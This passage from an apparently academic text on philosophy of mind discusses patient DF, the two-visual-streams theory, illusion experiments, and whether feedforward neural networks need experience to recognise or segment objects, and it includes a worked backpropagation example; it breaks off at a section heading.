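Patients with blindsight usually have to be asked to guess before they use what they cannot report seeing. A patient known as DF, who cannot tell whether a slot is vertical or horizontal, can post a card through it with little trouble and without being asked to guess. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale drew heavily on her case for their 1992 theory that healthy people also guide their hands with visual information they never experience. If the theory is right, every normal brain contains a capable visual system that works without experience, which makes the idea of an unconscious recogniser seem less strange.

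### Two visual streams

Signals leave V1 along two main routes. The ventral stream runs forward to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs up to the back of the parietal lobe. A theory from 1982 held that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them. Briscoe and Schwenkler (2015) explain in *Conscious Vision in Action* that, on this theory, both streams contribute to a single conscious picture of the world that serves both thought and action.

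Milner and Goodale divided the functions of the two streams differently. Suppose you want to drive in a nail. On their theory, the ventral stream lets you find the hammer, recognise it and decide to take it by the handle. It also produces conscious sight. The dorsal stream calculates how far and in which direction to move your hand, how to turn your wrist and how wide to open your fingers. Briscoe and Schwenkler quote Milner and Goodale's claim that the visual information used for these calculations "can never be experienced".

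### Patient DF

In 1988, at age 34, DF nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a poorly vented water heater while showering. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reviews what researchers have learned from her since. She still sees colours and textures, but she cannot recognise common objects by sight or tell simple shapes apart. Scans show damage on both sides of her brain to the lateral occipital cortex, a ventral area involved in recognising objects, but V1 is mostly intact.

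Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, describes the slot experiment, in which experimenters placed an upright disc in front of DF with a large slot set at a random angle. When they asked her to describe or otherwise indicate the angle, her answers bore little or no relation to it. When they asked her to reach out from arm's length and put her hand or a card into the slot, she did so easily. Her hand began turning the right way as soon as it left its starting position, so she was not finding the angle by bumping into the edges. In a second experiment, DF could not turn a card to match the slot while keeping her arm still, but she posted the same card through the slot accurately.

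Other experiments used rectangular blocks that differ in length and width but have the same surface area, colour, texture and weight. When people reach for a block, the hand opens wider than the block and then closes on it. The widest opening between finger and thumb, called the maximum grip aperture, increases steadily with the width of the block. DF's does too, though modestly less than other people's. But when she has to show a block's width with her finger and thumb instead of reaching for it, her answers do not vary with the width at all. She has no trouble with the gesture itself, since with her eyes closed she can show how wide 5 cm is as accurately as anyone.

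When experimenters showed DF a block, took it away and made her wait two seconds before grasping, her grip no longer bore any relation to the block's width. Healthy people still adjust their grip after 30 seconds. Whitwell and colleagues explain that a grasp at a remembered object depends on a stored percept, and DF never perceived the block's shape. She does remember familiar objects, and opens her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry.

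DF's actions are not entirely normal. In 2012 Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 people her age. She was slightly worse at posting, and when picking up pebble-like shapes she chose less suitable places for her fingers. Her dorsal stream is damaged too, which probably explains why she misses when she reaches for things at the edge of her visual field. Still, the gap between her actions and her perceptual reports was far larger than that of anyone in the comparison group.

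*The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions*, a recent review, describes patients with optic ataxia, a disorder that usually follows dorsal damage, as fluent in reporting what they see but severely impaired when they have to act on it. This pattern makes it unlikely that badly damaged vision is good enough for posting but not for reporting simply because posting is easier.

### Schenk's mirror

People touch a block when they grasp it, but not when they only indicate its width. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, proposed that DF uses this tactile feedback to make up for her poor vision of size. Schenk had her look at a block in a mirror and reach behind the mirror to where the block appeared to be. Her grip was normal when her fingers met a real block there, but when they closed on empty air, her grip no longer depended on the width of the block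 she saw.

Whitwell, Milner and Goodale reply that closing your fingers on air is pretending to grasp. Healthy people also move differently when they do this. Their grip aperture increases more steeply with the object's size, much as it does when they show a width by hand, which suggests that they are acting out what they perceive. DF cannot act out the shape because she does not perceive it.

They tested this reply with the same kind of mirror. This time, the block in the mirror varied in width, but the block behind it was always the same width. DF could therefore feel that she had reached a block, but not whether her grip had been right for the one in the mirror. Her grip still varied with the width of the block in the mirror. In another experiment, she picked up each block immediately after estimating its width, and her estimates did not improve. These results are strong evidence against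 the idea that DF gets the sizes from touch, although she seems to need some contact to keep using vision to control her grasp.

Schenk had earlier raised a different objection. DF did well on both perceptual and motor tasks when she had to locate a target relative to her hand, and badly on both when she had to locate it relative to another object. If this describes her injury correctly, she has lost one kind of spatial information, and her deficit need not be one of perception rather than action, or of conscious rather than unconscious vision.

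### Grip and visual illusions

With only a few patients to study, researchers looked for the same split in healthy people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks smaller inside a ring of large circles than inside a ring of small ones. In 1995 Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale built a version with discs that people could pick up. They reported that the illusion changed how people judged the discs' size but not how wide they opened their hands to grasp them. Many later authors have cited the experiment this way, but according to *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions*, the 1995 data show an effect on grip about 65% as large as the effect on judgement.

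Even the remaining gap may come from how the experimenters measured the illusion. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016) point out in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* that participants compared two discs, each in a misleading ring, but grasped only one. The illusion is about 50% larger when people compare the two discs directly than when they compare each one separately with a neutral disc and the two effects are added together.

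Some later experiments asked people to show the size with finger and thumb, which introduces another distortion. In one of them, a disc that was really 1 mm larger increased these estimates by about 1.6 mm. Grip aperture typically increases by only about 0.82 mm. Kopiske and colleagues therefore corrected each measurement:

$$i_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{i_{\text{raw}}}{s}\times\frac{100}{t}$$

Here $i_{\text{raw}}$ is the difference in millimetres between responses to the same disc in two different rings, *s* is how much the response grows when the disc grows by 1 mm, and *t* is the size of the disc in millimetres. The result is a percentage of the disc's size. If a ring made a 30 mm disc look 1 mm larger, manual estimates would rise by 1.6 mm and grip by 0.82 mm. The illusion would seem to affect the estimate almost twice as much, but after the correction both effects are 3.3%.

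In a preregistered study, Kopiske and colleagues tested 144 people in four laboratories, using discs 28, 30 or 32 mm wide. After correction, the standard illusion affected grip about as much as it affected three perceptual measures. People with a larger perceptual illusion tended to show a larger effect on grip, though these correlations were weak and only five of nine were statistically significant.

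Defenders of the two-streams theory had suggested that people adjust their grip to avoid the surrounding circles, as they would obstacles. In the usual display, the large circles leave room for the fingers around the disc, but the small ones are too close. If this explanation were right, people should open their hands wider whenever the circles are close, whatever their size. Kopiske and colleagues added displays with large circles nearby and small circles further away. People instead opened their hands wider for the disc with distant small circles, in line with how large the disc looked.

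Defenders of this illusion as evidence, such as Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), still hold that it barely affects grip. In *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, they tracked people's eyes to test whether people resist it just by looking only at the disc, and concluded that gaze does not explain the difference between grip and perception. But the study by Kopiske and colleagues is large and directly tests the main alternative explanation, so the Ebbinghaus illusion is now poor evidence for separate streams.

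Other illusions are better evidence. *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* reports an experiment where the longer of two objects looked shorter. People who grasped the objects with both hands opened their hands wider for the longer object (260 mm) than for the shorter one (253 mm). People who only indicated the sizes did the opposite, giving 205 mm for the longer object and 215 mm for the shorter one. *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture* (Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues, 2020) describes an illusion that changed judgements by about 10% but had no effect on grasping.

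Smeets and colleagues think people grasp an object by sending each finger to a position on its edge. This would explain how grip can resist a size illusion without a second, unconscious estimate of size. An illusion can distort an object's apparent size but not the apparent positions of its edges, in which case the grip will be correct. The Ebbinghaus illusion seems to distort both, which would explain why it affects grip. If this account is right, a grip that resists an illusion does not show that unconscious vision controls the hand, because people may consciously see the positions they are reaching for.

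### How separate the streams are

Fast corrections are harder to explain in this way. In experiments from the 1980s, a target moved while people were shifting their gaze towards it. They reported a single stationary target, yet they adjusted their pointing movements to its new position. In a 1991 experiment by Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod, people reached for whichever of three rods lit up and called out when they saw a light come on. Sometimes the light jumped to another rod during the reach. Briscoe and Schwenkler report that some people were surprised to find themselves lifting the new rod while they were still calling out. Calling out takes time, so this experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that the correction came before awareness, but in the pointing experiments people never noticed the change.

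Such corrections might be a special case. Signals pass between the streams, and Milner writes that the brain's subsystems are not insulated from one another. He and Goodale accept that the ventral stream helps to control how hard people grip an object and helps with delayed or awkward movements. In 2010 Thomas Schenk and Robert McIntosh went further and argued that the ventral stream contributes to every level of planning and programming an action. On their view, perhaps only fast corrections and some avoidance of obstacles are purely dorsal.

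Kozuch (2022), in *Conscious vision guides motor action—rarely*, reviews this evidence and concludes that information from conscious vision seldom reaches the dorsal stream and helps to steer the hand. Kozuch relies on cases in which the information that guides the hand is missing from experience, such as DF's grasping, and on a 2018 experiment with another size illusion. The researchers rotated the figure between trials to cancel out any effect of obstacle avoidance, and goggles blocked people's view once they started to move. The illusion still affected perception more than grip. Kozuch thinks it would be odd if unconscious vision guided the hand in these cases and conscious vision did so in all others.

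Briscoe and Schwenkler defend the view that conscious vision *sometimes* supplies the distances, angles and sizes for a movement, especially when the action is delicate, unfamiliar or difficult. They accept that people do simple, well-practised things automatically. Picking up a small disc or block is about as simple and well-practised as actions get, so we can infer little from the experiments about a surgeon trying a new technique. The evidence supports Kozuch's view of routine grasping but doesn't settle whether conscious vision guides other kinds of action.

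### Selecting the target without steering the hand

These findings interested philosophers because they seem to conflict with common sense. Clark (2001), in *Visual experience and motor action*, uses the term Assumption of Experience-Based Control for the common view that what we consciously see typically guides our fine movements from moment to moment. Clark thinks the two-streams theory casts serious doubt on this view and proposes a less direct role for experience. According to Clark (2007), *What reaching teaches*, experience helps us form plans and select targets and types of action. For example, when you want coffee, you see the cup and decide to take it by the handle, and a largely separate unconscious process guides your hand there.

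DF's behaviour fits this proposal. According to *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, she grasps objects well but does not choose the best part to hold for using them, such as the handle of a hammer. If experience of shape normally allows people to make this choice, then helping with such choices is an important contributing function of experience. But DF's injury destroyed much of the visual processing in her ventral stream along with her experience of shape, and the loss of processing alone could explain why she chooses badly. Her case is therefore better evidence about what can happen without experience than about what experience adds.

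The philosopher Morgan Wallhagen objected that Clark had left "control" and "guidance" too vague. He suggested that an experience guides a movement if it provides the information that the motor system uses to work out its instructions. He also argued that experiences might guide our movements without our noticing them or being able to report them. Clark replied that his argument survives once the terms are clear, and that such experiences do not rescue the common view. Like the dispute about Lamme's stage 3, Wallhagen's second objection depends on whether experience can occur without access, and anyone who accepts that it can has to take the objection seriously.

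Wu, in *The Case for Zombie Agency*, tries to prove that some of the visual states that control our actions are unconscious. The argument uses a 1998 experiment by Angela Haffenden and Goodale, in which people saw the Ebbinghaus discs and the lights went out as soon as they began to move. Grip aperture was about the same for both rings, but manual estimates followed the illusion. Wu reasons as follows:

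1. When the reach begins, the visual state that controls it represents the disc as having a certain size.
2. The person's conscious visual state represents the disc as having a different size.
3. If the controlling state were conscious too, the disc would look two different sizes at once.
4. The disc does not look two different sizes at once.
5. So the controlling state is not conscious.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on an experiment that later work on this illusion has made doubtful. But Wu notes that the argument also works for DF. Something in her visual system represents the block's width, while she seems to experience a coloured, textured thing with no definite width. Wu concludes only that *some* of the visual states that guide ordinary actions are unconscious. Showing that most are would require evidence from many more kinds of action.

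In *Embodied Demonstratives*, Mole rejects step 4. A pianist who plays by ear may hear a chord as one to play *thus*, with a certain arrangement of the fingers, but be unable to name its notes. Mole suggests that DF sees the slot as something to post a card into *thus*. Her experience would then contain the slot's angle in a form useful for reaching and almost nothing else. Similarly, a healthy person might see a disc as about so big and also as graspable *thus*, without noticing that the two sizes conflict.

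Wu objects that a gesture cannot pick out a size until the hand has made the gesture, which is too late to control the movement. Mole answers that a pianist can hear how to play a chord before touching the keys. This answer seems right, but it only shows that such experiences are possible.

In 2006 Schenk and Milner found that DF could tell squares from rectangles better than chance if she was starting to reach for them, even when she called out her answer before her hand moved. Mole takes this as evidence that she visually experiences their shape. Wu suggests that she may instead be experiencing her own preparation to move. On either account, the information that guides her hand is not completely separate from what she can report, so it is risky to treat her grasping as vision with no experience of shape. But if the experience only results from preparing the movement, it cannot be what sets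 her grip.

### Recognisers and the dorsal stream compared

Feedforward recognisers and the dorsal stream do different jobs, though both can seem to be examples of capable vision without experience. A recogniser outputs "hammer" for photographs that show a hammer in many positions and at many sizes. The dorsal stream has to determine the hammer's position and size relative to the body, but it need not identify the object as a hammer. In people, recognition is the job of the ventral stream, whose work is usually accompanied by experience.

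DF's injury took away both her ability to recognise shapes and her experience of them, so her case does not directly support step 3 of the argument, the claim that recognising objects does not require experience. Someone could even cite her case as evidence that recognition and experience belong together, although one injury can destroy two things that do not depend on each other. Her case does support the more general idea that a visual system can extract precise information and use it well without experience of what it represents.

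The evidence about the dorsal stream comes from people rather than networks, so it can show whether visual experience contributes to something people do, as well as whether it is necessary. If Milner and Goodale are right, visual experience contributes little to steering the hand in ordinary grasping.

Even if the dorsal stream guides action without experience and the networks recognise objects without it, it doesn't follow that experience has no function. Experience may still help us recognise things and choose among them, as Clark proposes. The evidence from the dorsal stream rules out at most one of many possible functions, whereas step 5 claims that experience may have none at all.

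The dorsal stream's guidance of action also differs from the feedforward sweep in that it can involve recurrence. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale attribute DF's grasping to "visual feedforward processing", but they mean that her brain sets her grip from what she is looking at, without relying on feedback from touch, not that signals pass through the dorsal stream only once. Dorsal areas have connections back to earlier areas, as ventral ones do, and a reach usually lasts several times as long as the feedforward sweep, so signals have plenty of time to return.

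This is awkward for recurrent processing theory. If recurrence among visual areas is enough for experience, the dorsal stream should produce experience too. A supporter could reply that experience requires recurrence that groups features into objects and separates them from their background, and that the dorsal stream lacks this kind. But to grasp a block across its width, the brain has to find the block's edges and distinguish them from the table's, which looks like at least a simple form of the same operation. The supporter would need evidence that the dorsal stream does this in a single pass or gets the result from elsewhere. The supporter could instead say that the dorsal stream produces experience that people cannot report. That would bring the theory close to Wallhagen's suggestion, and DF's grasping would no longer be an example of unconscious vision.

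None of this refutes step 2, the claim that there is no visual experience without recurrence. Unconscious processing in a recurrent dorsal stream would show only that recurrence is not *sufficient* for experience. But it would not support step 2 either, because the processing would be unconscious for some reason other than a lack of recurrence. The dorsal stream might be unconscious because of the kind of information it processes. If the ventral stream's work is conscious because it represents what things are, and not because it is recurrent, then a feedforward recogniser shares the relevant feature, unlike the dorsal stream, and it is no longer safe to assume that the recogniser experiences nothing.

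## Perceptual organisation and learning as functions of conscious vision

Step 4 of the argument is that object recognition is not the function of visual experience. Lamme agrees if recognising an object only means assigning it to a category, because he thinks the feedforward sweep does that unconsciously. He proposes that conscious vision instead organises scenes that no specialised part of the visual system can make sense of alone, and trains the visual system to deal with similar scenes unconsciously later. Feedforward networks are relevant to both proposals, because some separate objects from their backgrounds and all had to be trained.

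### Problems that no single module can solve

In *The Crack of Dawn* (2015), Lamme ranks visual problems by how much processing they need. The brain has fixed connections for common and important problems, so it can detect food, mates and dangerous animals very quickly. Seeing food behind a leaf takes slightly longer, because the brain has to relate neighbouring parts of the image, but food is partly hidden often enough for many of the necessary connections to be fixed too. A camouflaged animal in a crowded forest is much harder to see. It differs from its surroundings only slightly in texture or motion, and the brain has to combine the responses of many neurons to find it.

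Lamme suggests that this flexible combining is the function of consciousness in vision. He calls the idea the SUPER-property, after the "super-positioned" representation it produces. On this view, a representation requires consciousness, and brings experience with it, when no single dedicated module can produce it and several modules have to interact.

Lamme's other main example is faces. *Categorization*, an earlier part of the same chapter, contrasts a neuron that signals "face" with a person who sees the sad, brown face of a friend called Peter. The neuron responds to faces of almost any colour, size or expression, so its response carries little information about which face is there. The person sees all these properties together and can tell Peter's face from countless other things. In monkeys, face neurons distinguish faces from other objects with their first impulses. They begin to distinguish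 viewpoints and expressions about 50 milliseconds later, and responses to a particular individual seen from any angle take about 200 milliseconds. By then, recurrent processing is under way. This timing fits Lamme's proposal, but it does not show that identifying a friend requires recurrence. Engineers routinely train feedforward networks to tell individual people apart.

One might object that people also consciously see very simple things, such as a black line on a white page, which seem to pose no problem for the visual system. Lamme replies that many visual areas represent the line at different scales, and that only recurrent processing combines these representations into one precise line with a colour, a depth and a background. He points out that lines are easier to mask than faces, and that blindsight patients judge the tilt of lines less well than people who consciously see them. He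 also thinks the visual system integrates as much as it can unless something interrupts it, even when the task doesn't require it. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that experience often occurs where it isn't needed.

Lamme also considers a less exciting explanation, that organisation and consciousness go together because organisation takes longer. Information has to travel about 20 millimetres across the cortex before a V1 neuron's response can depend on whether its patch belongs to the textured square or to the background. Sideways connections within V1 carry signals at roughly 0.35 metres per second, so a direct trip would take nearly 60 milliseconds. Feedback connections are ten times faster, but their signals must pass through several areas. Lamme suspects that a visual function may depend on consciousness simply because of the distance, number of steps and time involved, rather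 than because it is sophisticated. If so, a system that reached the same result by a shorter route might not need consciousness.

### Grouping without seeing

The proposal predicts that people are bad at perceptually organising things they do not consciously see. Many experiments on this use the Kanizsa figure. Turning its notched discs destroys the illusory triangle but leaves the discs otherwise unchanged, so experimenters can separate the effects of grouping from those of local features.

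In Fahrenfort and colleagues' 2017 experiment, masking abolished the signals for the triangle and distraction did not, but masking also made people much worse at the task than distraction did, which could have explained the difference. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) removed this problem in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*. Thirty people watched a rapid sequence of red shapes containing two black targets, and reported whether each target had an illusory triangle. The researchers made the second target hard to see either by masking it or by showing it 200 or 300 milliseconds after the first, while people were still busy with the first. They adjusted the contrast of the mask until people did equally well in both conditions.

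Classifiers were then used to identify features of the target from electrical activity at the scalp. After about 80 milliseconds, they could detect the figure's orientation from its local contrast, and masking and distraction had little effect on this. Between 200 and 250 milliseconds, activity over the back of the head revealed whether the triangle was present, and masking weakened this signal more than distraction did. A later signal, between 375 and 475 milliseconds, was equally weak in both conditions and closely matched how well people performed. These results support Lamme's view that masking disrupts the organisation of the image, whereas inattention mostly disrupts later processing. They are less informative about whether unconscious grouping is possible, because the mask was weak enough for people to detect the triangle on many trials.

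In *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016) hid the discs themselves from awareness. In one experiment, people had to judge the orientation of an illusory shape. In another, they did a location task that is easier when an illusory contour is present. The results suggest that people do not perceive illusory contours when they are unaware of the discs.

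Wang, Weng and He (2012), in *Perceptual Grouping without Awareness*, came to a different conclusion using continuous flash suppression. They showed flickering patterns to one eye while a figure gradually gained contrast in the other, and people pressed a key when they noticed anything on either side. On average, people noticed the Kanizsa triangle after 1.94 seconds and the same discs turned at random after 2.40 seconds. A second experiment compared the triangle with a symmetrical figure made by turning all the discs by 180 degrees. People noticed the triangle after 2.41 seconds and the other figure after 3.04 seconds.

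To test whether people simply notice a triangle sooner once it starts to become visible, Wang and colleagues showed the figures to both eyes, blended into the flickering patterns. The triangle's advantage shrank from 466 to 77 milliseconds in the first experiment and from 629 to 175 in the second. They concluded that the brain had treated the grouped discs differently before anyone saw them. But they tested only 22 people, and a figure just emerging from suppression may not look the same as one fading in for both eyes. They do not claim that the brain had constructed the illusory contours, so their result is compatible with Banica and Schwarzkopf's.

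Other evidence also suggests that some grouping happens unconsciously. Lamme cites a report that blindsight patients see Kanizsa figures when one of the discs lies in the blind part of the visual field, so an unseen disc can contribute to a shape the patient sees. In a 2014 experiment by Nathan Faivre and Christof Koch, people's visual systems integrated the motion of invisible stimuli over 100 milliseconds, but not over 400 milliseconds or longer. Lamme grants in a footnote that the brain can separate a face from a blank background without consciousness.

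The answer also depends on how researchers measure awareness. Prieto, Montoro and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing*, ran four experiments with large shapes made of small ones, such as a square made of circles. One earlier group had concluded that people register the small shapes unconsciously but need consciousness to group them. Another, using a different measure of awareness and a different analysis, had found that people can group them unconsciously too. Prieto and colleagues collected several measures of awareness together, and these agreed closely, but different methods of analysis led to different conclusions about how much participants had processed unconsciously.

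Consciousness does not seem necessary for all grouping, even in people. Lamme's proposal is more plausible for grouping that spans a large part of the image or a long interval, since there is little evidence that people group things this way without consciously seeing them.

Even a perfect correlation between grouping and conscious vision would not show that consciousness does the grouping. *Invisibility and interpretation* (Herzog, Hermens and Öğmen, 2014) presents evidence that whether people see an element can depend strongly on how it groups with other elements. This suggests that grouping happens first and determines what people see. The order matters little if experience is identical to the recurrent process that organises the image. But if experience is a further result of that process, it occurs too late to contribute to the organisation.

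### Drugs that affect grouping

Masks and flickering patterns add something to the image, so researchers have also tried to change grouping with drugs. The NMDA receptor, one of several types of receptor for the transmitter glutamate, passes current only when other inputs have already made the nerve cell active, so it is well suited to amplifying a response that forward connections have started. In monkeys, blocking NMDA receptors in V1 weakened the late figure-ground signal, while blocking AMPA receptors, another type of glutamate receptor, weakened the first response to the image.

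*NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception* (Meuwese, van Loon et al., 2013) tested whether blocking NMDA receptors makes people worse at grouping. Sixteen people received a low dose of ketamine in one session and saline in another. On each trial they identified a letter in the centre of the screen, then reported whether three slanted lines among many horizontal ones formed a row or a column. Ketamine made them worse at both tasks, especially the line task. People who felt more sedated did not do significantly worse on the line task.

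These results fit the idea that NMDA receptors support grouping in people. However, two-thirds of the participants reported reduced sharpness of vision, dizziness and confusion. Blurred vision alone could make slanted lines harder to find. All of the participants could tell which session involved ketamine. The experiment also did not measure whether people's experience of the lines changed, so it cannot show whether experience helped them group the lines.

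In *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing during perceptual integration*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) expected memantine, a milder drug that also blocks NMDA receptors, to weaken the brain signal for the Kanizsa triangle. Instead, it strengthened the signal, first in 29 people and then in 27 others. The effect was clear only when the triangle was unmasked and relevant to the task. People did not get better at detecting the triangle, perhaps because they were already nearly perfect when there was no mask.

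Memantine and ketamine also affect other receptors, and they act on different groups of NMDA receptors, which might explain why their effects differ. *N-methyl d-aspartate receptor hypofunction reduces visual contextual integration* (Schielke and Krekelberg, 2021) reports that reducing the function of these receptors in macaques weakened the influence of a pattern's surroundings on how the animals judged its contrast. NMDA receptors therefore probably help relate distant parts of an image, but the drug studies reveal little about what experience adds.

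### How deep networks deal with backgrounds

Recurrent processing theory holds that feedforward networks are not conscious, so if organising a scene required consciousness in any system, no such network could do it. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), including Lamme's long-standing collaborator Steven Scholte, tested how well these networks separate objects from their backgrounds. They cut 27 kinds of object, such as china cabinets and school buses, out of photographs and pasted them onto a white, typical or unusual background. They then gave the pictures to seven versions of ResNet with 6 to 152 layers.

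Thirty-eight people did a similar task, in which each picture appeared for 32 milliseconds, followed by a mask. They recognised the objects best on white, less well on typical backgrounds and worst on unusual ones. So at a brief glance, people do not fully separate an object from its surroundings. The networks also did worst on unusual backgrounds, but the gap between typical and unusual backgrounds shrank as the networks got deeper. The 6-layer network did better with a typical background than with none, which suggests that it was partly recognising the kitchen instead of the dishwasher. The background mattered much less for the deepest networks, as it does for people who see such pictures without a mask.

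Seijdel and colleagues checked this explanation by adding visual noise to parts of the pictures. When the noise covered only the object, the networks' accuracy fell modestly on typical backgrounds and severely on unusual ones, so the networks had been using the typical backgrounds as clues. When the noise covered only an unusual background, accuracy improved, so that background had been interfering with recognition. They also slid a grey patch over each picture and measured how much this reduced the network's score for the correct category. Covering the background reduced the score less in deeper networks.

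Training gave similar results. The researchers trained networks with 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers on about 9,000 pictures of animals, either cut out or in their original scenes. All four learned faster at first from the cut-out animals. Some of this advantage lasted throughout training in the 6-layer network, but it soon disappeared in the deeper networks, as if they had learned to separate the animals from the background.

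A recurrent network in the same study had similar results to a very deep feedforward one, so extra layers may do what extra time does in the brain. But this comparison is weak because the recurrent network also differed from its feedforward counterpart in other ways. The main result is that a network without recurrence can learn to rely mostly on the object and largely ignore its surroundings.

### Is ignoring a background the same as organising a scene?

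People looking at Lamme's textured square see the background as a surface that continues behind the square, whereas a network could correctly output "china cabinet" by responding to glass doors and ignoring everything else. It might give the same output for a picture with two cabinets, and that output would not indicate which door belonged to which cabinet. Seijdel and colleagues call what their networks do "implicit" segmentation, and they accept that some tasks, such as following one curve among several, seem to require more explicit grouping.

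Other networks do produce explicit groupings. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to an object or to the background. Seijdel and colleagues used one, Mask R-CNN, to cut out the animals for their training experiment. Such networks are now common. Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, outlines an object when a user clicks on it, and its 2025 successor, SAM 3, can outline everything in a picture that matches a short phrase. Both can do this for a still photograph in one forward pass through a fixed series of layers. Researchers have also trained feedforward networks to outline camouflaged animals, the problem Lamme uses to illustrate the need for consciousness, and these networks often succeed.

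Labelling pixels is much closer to what Lamme means by organisation. The labels mark which parts of the image belong together and where one object ends and another begins. They usually leave out what lies behind the object, but a network can be trained to estimate that too. A network can also estimate depth, motion and colour and attach them to each object. It is hard to name a result of perceptual organisation that a feedforward network could not be trained to produce.

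One could reply that organisation is a process, in which visual areas exchange signals until they settle on an interpretation, rather than a result. A feedforward network would then organise nothing, however accurate its outlines. But this makes the claim that organisation needs recurrence true by definition, and we would still need a reason to think that this process achieves something other processes cannot.

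A defender of the SUPER-property could also argue that a network trained to find camouflaged animals is itself a dedicated module. Its success would then not contradict the proposal, which covers only problems that no single module can solve. This is a fair reading of Lamme's definition, but it would mean that which problems require consciousness depends on which modules a system has. The human brain has no module for most of the odd scenes people see, so it may have to combine several, while a network trained on a million outlined objects may not need to.

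The SUPER-property therefore does not describe a necessary function of experience, at least for the kinds of segmentation that networks can learn. One could defend the narrower claim that no system can cope with an open-ended variety of new visual problems without flexible combination. The networks' trouble with objects in unusual poses gives this claim some support. But that trouble may reflect the limits of their training, and flexible combination might not have to be conscious.

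It is still plausible that conscious vision contributes to perceptual organisation. People have trouble grouping distant elements that they do not consciously see, and the signals in V1 that mark out a figure seem to depend on recurrent processing. If that recurrent processing is the experience, then experience helps people to organise difficult scenes. The success of a segmentation network does not count against this, because experience could help people do a task that the network does by other means.

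### Conscious practice and unconscious skill

In *The impact of conscious vision on the brain*, a later part of the 2015 chapter, Lamme also proposes that when the same problem keeps coming up, the brain gradually builds connections that solve it more quickly. Processing that was once slow and conscious becomes fast and unconscious. Lamme calls this the LEARN-property: representations that require consciousness also set off learning, which makes similar representations depend less on consciousness in future.

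If experience is needed to acquire a skill but not to use it afterwards, that would explain why so much of adult vision is unconscious. It would also make a trained feedforward recogniser a poor test of what consciousness does, because we should expect a system that has already acquired the skill to work without experience.

Lamme's evidence is mostly about brain mechanisms. Practice makes people better at finding textured figures, but the improvement in one quarter of the visual field does not carry over to another. This suggests that practice changes early visual areas, where each neuron responds to only a small patch of the visual field. Children get better at linking elements into a contour as they grow up, and feedback seems to help reorganise the brain as people learn new shapes. NMDA receptors are also central to strengthening connections between neurons, so the receptors that support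 grouping may support learning as well.

A more striking example uses Mooney images, which are photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white. Most people can't tell what such an image shows until they see the original photograph. Afterwards they recognise it easily, and their brain's response to it becomes more like the response to the original. Lamme reports that ketamine disrupted this rapid change in V1 but not in higher visual areas, as one would expect if the drug blocked feedback to V1.

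These findings link learning to feedback and NMDA receptors, but they do not show that learning depends on experience, because a process can use the same mechanisms as experience without being conscious. Noorman and colleagues also divided their memantine experiment into four periods and found no sign that the drug affected how people's ability to detect the triangle changed over time. However, people could already detect the unmasked triangle almost perfectly, so they had little left to learn.

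### Sending errors backwards

Training a feedforward network uses signals that run backwards, but the trained network needs only a forward pass to use the skill it has learned. This resembles the history Lamme describes closely enough to raise the question of whether a network might have experiences while it is learning.

A tiny network with one number at each stage is enough to show what the backward signals do. The input is *x* = 1. The first connection multiplies it by $w_1 = 0.5$, giving *h* = 0.5. The second multiplies that by $w_2 = 2$, giving the output *y* = 1. Suppose the correct answer is *t* = 2. If the error is defined as $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, it is 0.5 here. Backpropagation works out how quickly the error would change with each connection:

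$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (y-t)\,h = -0.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (y-t)\,w_2\,x = -2$$

Both numbers are negative, so increasing either connection would reduce the error. If the algorithm increases each connection by a tenth of these amounts, ignoring the minus signs, $w_1$ becomes 0.7 and $w_2$ becomes 2.05. The next output is 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, which is closer to 2.

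The formula for $w_1$ contains $w_2$ because the error at the output has to pass back through the second connection before it can be used to adjust the first. Signals do travel backwards in this sense, but *h* stays at 0.5 while the algorithm calculates the changes. The backward signal therefore changes how the network will respond to the next image, but not its response to the present one. Recurrent processing theory is about activity being revised while the person is still looking, which backpropagation does not do.

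This kind of learning does not require backward signals. One could raise $w_1$ slightly, from 0.5 to 0.51, and run the network forwards again. The output would be 1.02 and the error would fall from 0.5 to 0.4802, a rate of −1.98, which is almost the same answer as before. Doing this for all of AlexNet's 60 million adjustable numbers would take about 60 million forward passes for every adjustment, which is too slow to be practical, but in principle it would produce practically the same trained network. If backward signals made training conscious, training with them would involve experience and this slower method would not, although both teach the network the same thing.

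Training is recurrent only in a looser sense than Lamme's, in that earlier outputs affect later ones through the changed connections. In that sense, almost anything that adapts to its own mistakes would be recurrent. Lamme even speculates in a footnote that an exchange of information might produce no experience if it ran much faster than in the brain, as in a supercomputer, or much slower, as in a plant.

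So if recurrent processing theory is right, the network probably has no experience during training either. In that case, it learned to recognise objects without experiencing them, and experience is not necessary for this kind of learning. This goes further than step 3 of the argument, which is only about what a network can do after training.

Networks trained on ImageNet learned from conscious people, who looked at the photographs and wrote the labels. But networks can also learn a great deal from unlabelled images, for example by predicting parts that have been covered up, and then need only a small amount of labelled data. People still chose what to photograph, but it is hard to see why they would have to do so consciously for the learning to work.

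The networks don't show whether conscious experience helps people to learn, because people and networks learn very differently. A person can recognise a Mooney image after seeing the original photograph once, whereas networks usually train on a great many photographs of each category. Conscious experience may be part of what makes human learning so fast, but many other differences between people and networks could explain the speed, including everything people have learned before the experiment.

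### Learning from things people do not see

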